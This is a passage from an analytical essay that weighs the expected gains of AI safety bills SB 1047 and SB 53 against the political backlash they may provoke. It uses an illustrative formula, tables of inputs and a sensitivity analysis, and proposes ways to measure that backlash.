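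Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, provides the clearest case of an evaluator blaming a movement's own strategy for backlash. In *Robust to Risk*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that climate philanthropy provoked a significant backlash by investing almost entirely in coalitions suited to favorable conditions. In the United States, donors gave left-leaning environmental groups at least ten times as much as right-of-center ones. When the backlash came in 2025, the government repealed about half of American climate policy and funding. The remaining half was still more than the country had in early 2021, so the push left a gain in policy, but Ackva and colleagues do not estimate the harm from the backlash to weigh against it. They recommend funding groups across the political spectrum and choosing projects that would still work under a hostile government.

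That remedy may be better than a more careful calculation, since a funder can diversify without knowing s. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to launch a particular bill this year.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Applying the formula to the two California bills requires a range for every input. Both bills faced largely the same opposition and the same possible federal law, so they share d, F, C and R. They differ in chance of success, strictness and share of the provocation. Each cell gives a pessimistic, a middle and an optimistic value, all illustrative.

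| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 |
| v | 10, 20, 40 | 2, 5, 10 |
| T | 3, 4, 10 | 3, 4, 10 |
| s | 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 |
| d | 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 |
| F | 200 | 200 |
| C | 20, 10, 5 | 20, 10, 5 |
| R | 5, 10, 20 | 5, 10, 20 |
| Expected gain | 6, 28, 200 | 3.6, 16, 90 |
| Backlash cost | 23.8, 4.5, −0.5 | 9.5, 1.5, −0.1 |
| Net | −17.8, 23.5, 200.5 | −5.9, 14.5, 90.1 |

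SB 1047's chance of success is how likely it looked before the veto. The legislature favored the bill, but Newsom had warned in May against overregulating. SB 53 had better odds because it grew out of a report he had commissioned. SB 1047 gets the higher v because it was stricter. The low T applies if Congress overrides state laws within a few years, and the high T if it doesn't and technology makes the rules obsolete within a decade.

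The estimated share of super PAC strength that each bill provoked is a portion of the 20 to 50 percent attributed to all the early wins together. SB 1047 is assigned about half of that, because it led investors to build their first network against a safety bill. SB 53 is assigned much less, because Leading the Future had launched before the bill passed and its first target was the sponsor of a different law.

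Both bills have a positive net value with the middle inputs and a negative one with the pessimistic inputs. The pessimistic column is more extreme than it looks because it sets every input to its worst value at once. Rethink Priorities warns that its own model treats inputs as independent when some are probably correlated, and the same caution applies here. Strong opposition would tend to raise both d and C, which makes the bad cases more likely. But a law that achieves very little should also provoke little backlash, so a low v combined with a high s is less plausible for SB 53.

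Newsom's veto of SB 1047 reduced its gain to zero and left only the cost, 4.5 in the middle case. But the veto also led to SB 53. If the fight over SB 1047 raised the chance of a law like SB 53 by 40 percentage points, that increase is worth 0.4 × 5 × 4 = 8, which is more than the failed push cost. In the pessimistic case, the same increase is worth only 2.4 against a cost of 23.8. The value credited to SB 1047 has to be subtracted from SB 53's, which leaves SB 53 with a net value of 6.5 in the middle case.

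SB 53 may also have made a federal law more likely. The House draft from Obernolte and Trahan, for example, took its safety rules from state laws. This effect would go outside the formula's parentheses because it doesn't depend on the opposition. If SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it raised the chance of a federal law by two percentage points, that adds 0.02 × 200 = 4, well above the middle estimate of SB 53's backlash cost.

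The same draft shows that some of the fall in d may have nothing to do with opponents. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks the bill was never going to pass, but worries that politicians who want to try a compromise on AI safety will now expect the same treatment. Whether the groups were right depends on how good a deal they can get later. Either way, safety advocates helped to stop this federal bill, so an estimate of backlash should not attribute its failure to the industry's super PACs or to the laws that provoked them.

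### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the worked example, where the net is 11, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Net at low end | Net at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 2 to 20 | −5 | 31 |
| T | 3 to 10 | 6 | 41 |
| q | 0.2 to 0.9 | −1 | 27 |
| d | 0.05 to 0.4 | 17 | −4 |
| s | 0.05 to 0.5 | 18.5 | 5 |
| F | 100 to 400 | 15.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 to 20 | 12.5 | 8 |
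| R | 5 to 20 | 9.5 | 14 |

The value of the win affects the result more than campaign money or the provoked share does. Campaign money, which gets most of the news coverage, enters through C and R, which barely change the result within these ranges. The provoked share, which people argue about most, does not make the net result negative on its own. The Clean Air Act would pass this test easily, while a law that only makes companies publish what they already do could fail it even if the backlash were mild.

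Better evidence on v should therefore come first, and SB 53 will produce some. Researchers could compare each company's testing before and after the law took effect in January 2026, and check whether any developer delayed or changed a release to meet one of its requirements. If the companies did nothing differently, v is close to zero for now, although the reports the law requires may still help regulators write a better law.

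The next Congress's decision on whether to override the states will directly test T. Advocates could write down their estimate of q when each bill is introduced and compare the estimates with the outcomes after a dozen bills, which would at least show whether they are usually too hopeful.

The damage to later laws, d, is the hardest cost to measure and could be the largest. Even people who have worked on AI policy disagree about its sign. In a discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one participant insists that bipartisan advocacy is "harmless", which implies that d is zero for advocates who work with both parties. SB 53 is a partial counterexample, since David Sacks used it against Anthropic despite a unanimous vote for it in the California Senate.

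Forecasts could narrow the range of estimates for d with less work than any study of past campaigns. Before a state votes on a safety bill, an organization could ask a panel of forecasters for the chance that Congress passes a strong frontier AI law by 2030, first assuming the state bill passes and then assuming it fails. A third question, assuming nobody had proposed the bill, would help show how much a failed push lowers that chance. The answers would be opinions, but the panel would give them before the outcome was known, and its record on other bills would show how far to trust them.

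Interviews and legislative records could supplement the forecasts. Evaluators of defensive advocacy, which tries to stop bad policies, already count outcomes such as bills never introduced, bills that fail on the floor and supportive candidates who win office, according to AEA365. The same counts would help here. A researcher could ask congressional offices which AI bills they had considered and dropped since 2024, and why, and compare the answers from offices that a super PAC had threatened with those from offices it had ignored.
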